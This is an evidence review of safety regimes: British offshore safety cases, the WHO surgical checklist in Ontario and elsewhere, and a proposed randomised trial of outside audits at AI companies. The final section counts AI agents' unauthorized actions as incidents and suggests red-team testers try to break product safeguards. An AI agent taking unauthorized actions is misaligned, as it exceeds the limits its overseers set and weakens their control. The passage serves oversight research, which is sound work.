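Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations since the 1990s, after the Piper Alpha fire. The 70% cut in the risk of death often quoted as a sign of success was a prediction. It comes from HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), in which the regulator added up the companies' own risk estimates in 13 safety cases. Expected deaths would fall from 4 a year to 1.19 once the companies finished their planned improvements. For the 2,254 people who worked on these installations, the average yearly risk of death would fall from about 1 in 560 to about 1 in 1,900.

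Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the reduction, and HSE acknowledged that commercial plans and other rules had contributed to it. Only nine of 21 companies in an accompanying survey said the regulations had directly influenced their safety management systems. Most of the others named the public inquiry that had recommended the regulations. The effects of the inquiry and the regulations are nearly impossible to separate, because companies began to change before the law required them to. Complying cost the industry an estimated £1.2–1.4 billion by the end of 1995.

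Later data show what happened to leaks of oil and gas, which can lead to fires and explosions. Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp, in *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?*, found that leaks fell by about 3% a year between 1995 and 2011, after allowing for the age, type, location and water depth of installations. Over the whole period, that would be a fall of about 40%. They credit the companies and the regulator, but the evidence doesn't support so firm a conclusion:

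- The data start after the rules came in, so there is no earlier trend to compare with.
- There is no comparison group of installations outside the rules.
- The trend is no longer statistically significant once the analysis includes the price of oil, which affects how much companies spend on safety.
- Estimates for individual years show about the same leak rate in 2004 as in 1995. The clear drop came in 2008 and 2009, some 15 years after the rules took effect.

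The estimate for 2011 is nearly five times the 1995 level, so the yearly figures also need some caution.

Fatal accidents offshore have become much rarer, and Vinnem (2023), in *Worldwide improvement in offshore risk levels*, notes that a few years now often pass between them in the North Sea. The improvement extends beyond Britain, which suggests that better technology and practice worldwide caused some of it. But comparing Britain with other countries does not cleanly isolate the effect of the British rules either, since 15 of 16 oil companies in HSE's survey said those rules had improved their operations abroad.

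HSE's more recent review relied heavily on opinion. Burger (2019), in *Post Implementation Review (PIR) of The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive)*, judged the system "fit for purpose" after surveys, workshops and interviews with companies, safety representatives and inspectors. These people know the system well, but many helped build or run it. Some complained that safety cases kept growing and getting harder to use.

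### The surgical checklist

A hospital can formally adopt a safety procedure and see little change in its results. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, such as confirming the patient's identity and the planned operation. In the first international study, published in 2009, eight hospitals introduced the checklist, after which in-hospital deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and complications from 11% to 7%. Thousands of hospitals then adopted it.

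Starting in July 2010, Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical safety checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared outcomes at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after they introduced the checklist, with more than 100,000 operations in each period. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

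The checklist may still have reduced deaths. The data are compatible with anything from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase, but not with anything like the halving reported in 2009. If the small fall was real, it would amount to about 250 fewer deaths a year in the province.

In *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?*, by Urbach, Dimick and colleagues, two pairs of surgeons explain the difference in opposite ways. Each pair includes the lead author of the study it favours.

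Surgical checklists may not reduce harm if hospitals implement them poorly. Alex Haynes and Atul Gawande argue that the checklist works by improving communication, so hospitals have to train teams to use it. Ontario's hospitals reported using it in at least 98% of operations after June 2010, but *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*, in The Hospitalist, reports a Harvard specialist's doubts about such figures. At one Dutch hospital, staff fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations after it became compulsory. Scotland gave hospitals much more support. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* reports that surgical deaths there fell by 36.6%, with no similar trend among patients who did not have surgery.

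**The first result was exaggerated.** David Urbach and Justin Dimick reply that surgical deaths were already falling, and that the most impressive studies pick out the hospitals or patients who did best. The Dutch figures support them. Compared with before the checklist was introduced, the odds of death were 77% lower when staff completed it, but 57% higher when they didn't use it at all. Skipping the checklist could hardly have made surgery more dangerous than it was before the checklist existed, so staff had probably skipped it for sicker or more urgent patients. People may also work more carefully when they know researchers are watching, and journals are more likely to publish successes.

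Both sides cite South Carolina, where deaths fell by 22% at hospitals that completed a training programme built around the checklist, but not across the state as a whole. Haynes and Gawande attribute the fall to proper training, while Urbach and Dimick think those hospitals were ready to improve anyway.

The surgical checklist may help most where care is worse to begin with. *Pooled analysis of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist use and mortality* found the largest absolute benefits in emergency surgery in poorer countries, where more patients die. *World Health Organization (WHO) surgical safety checklist implementation* gives a similar explanation for a fall of almost 30% in the odds of death at a Chilean hospital.

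The implementation argument is plausible, but most Ontario hospitals did more than fill in forms. Of the 101 hospitals, 97 ran an education programme or made some other special effort, though the province did not require team training. Longer study periods gave similar results, which weakens the objection that the researchers measured too soon. The one published randomised trial, in two hospitals, found fewer complications but no significant fall in deaths. Requiring a checklist and counting completed forms is therefore a poor way to save lives, and how much a well-supported checklist adds is still uncertain.

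### Four parts of a safety regime

A regime can combine a written process, numerical limits, outside inspection and learning from incidents. The evidence for each is very uneven.

| Part | Most relevant evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Written process | 20% fewer injuries and illnesses at certified American sites; no significant change after Ontario's checklists | Moderate for common injuries when outsiders audit it; weak for a process alone |
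| Numerical limits | Long use in aviation and nuclear power, always alongside other rules | Very weak, because no study described here tests a limit by itself |
| Outside inspection | 9.5% fewer injuries after random inspections in California | Moderate to good for common injuries; unknown for disasters |
| Learning from incidents | Histories of the Space Shuttle and nuclear power | Weak and mixed |

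The effect of numerical risk limits is hard to measure because regulators usually introduce them alongside other changes. Aircraft makers, for example, had to follow many other rules besides the one-in-a-billion limit. HSE's limits on individual risk probably explain little of British industry's safety, since most companies stay well below them anyway.

The evidence is mixed on whether organisations learn from incidents. The Space Shuttle became much safer after its accidents, but Rose and Sweeting found little or no sign of such learning in nuclear power. An organisation can also record an incident without acting on it.

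### A comparable test for AI companies

Only 12 companies have published frontier safety frameworks. That is too few to compare companies that have adopted a standard with those that haven't, because a single bad release could decide the result. Researchers could instead compare teams or products within a company.

The six companies that promised the White House they would hire outside auditors have a good opportunity to test whether audits reduce harm, because an auditor can't examine everything at once. Suppose a company has 40 teams that use AI agents. The auditor could examine 20 teams chosen at random in the first year and the rest in the second. The company would then compare how many unauthorized actions agents in each group took per million tasks.

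If audits cut these incidents by 10%, the company would need about 1,500 incidents in the unaudited group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If audits halved them, about 50 would be enough. These figures assume that the groups do equal amounts of work and that incidents are independent. One faulty model update could cause hundreds of incidents, in which case the company would need far more data.

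The test would need several kinds of record:

- **Counts from before the audits**, to show whether the two groups were already different.
- **The same detection in both groups.** A team that starts looking harder will find more incidents, and could seem to have become less safe. An outsider should run the same monitoring everywhere and check a random sample of tasks.
- **Observed use of safeguards.** Ontario shows why a company's statement that staff completed every review is not enough. An observer should check whether reviewers read the code and whether they ever stopped anything.
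- **Dates of model and software changes**, so that researchers don't credit the auditor with an improvement that came from a new model.
- **Causes and repairs.** If the company sent incident reports to some teams earlier than others, again by lot, researchers could see whether the same mistake recurred less often among those that got them first.

Audited teams may pass on what they learn to unaudited teams, as oil companies did when they applied British methods abroad. This would make the audits look less useful than they were. The companies would also have to agree in advance to let an outside researcher publish the result, even if it was disappointing.

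Fewer unauthorised actions would not show that a catastrophe had become less likely, because measures that prevent one may not prevent the other. To assess safeguards against severe misuse, skilled testers could try to break those on randomly chosen audited and unaudited products, without knowing which had been audited. If the audited products took much longer to break, researchers would have direct evidence that their safeguards were stronger, without having to wait for an attack.
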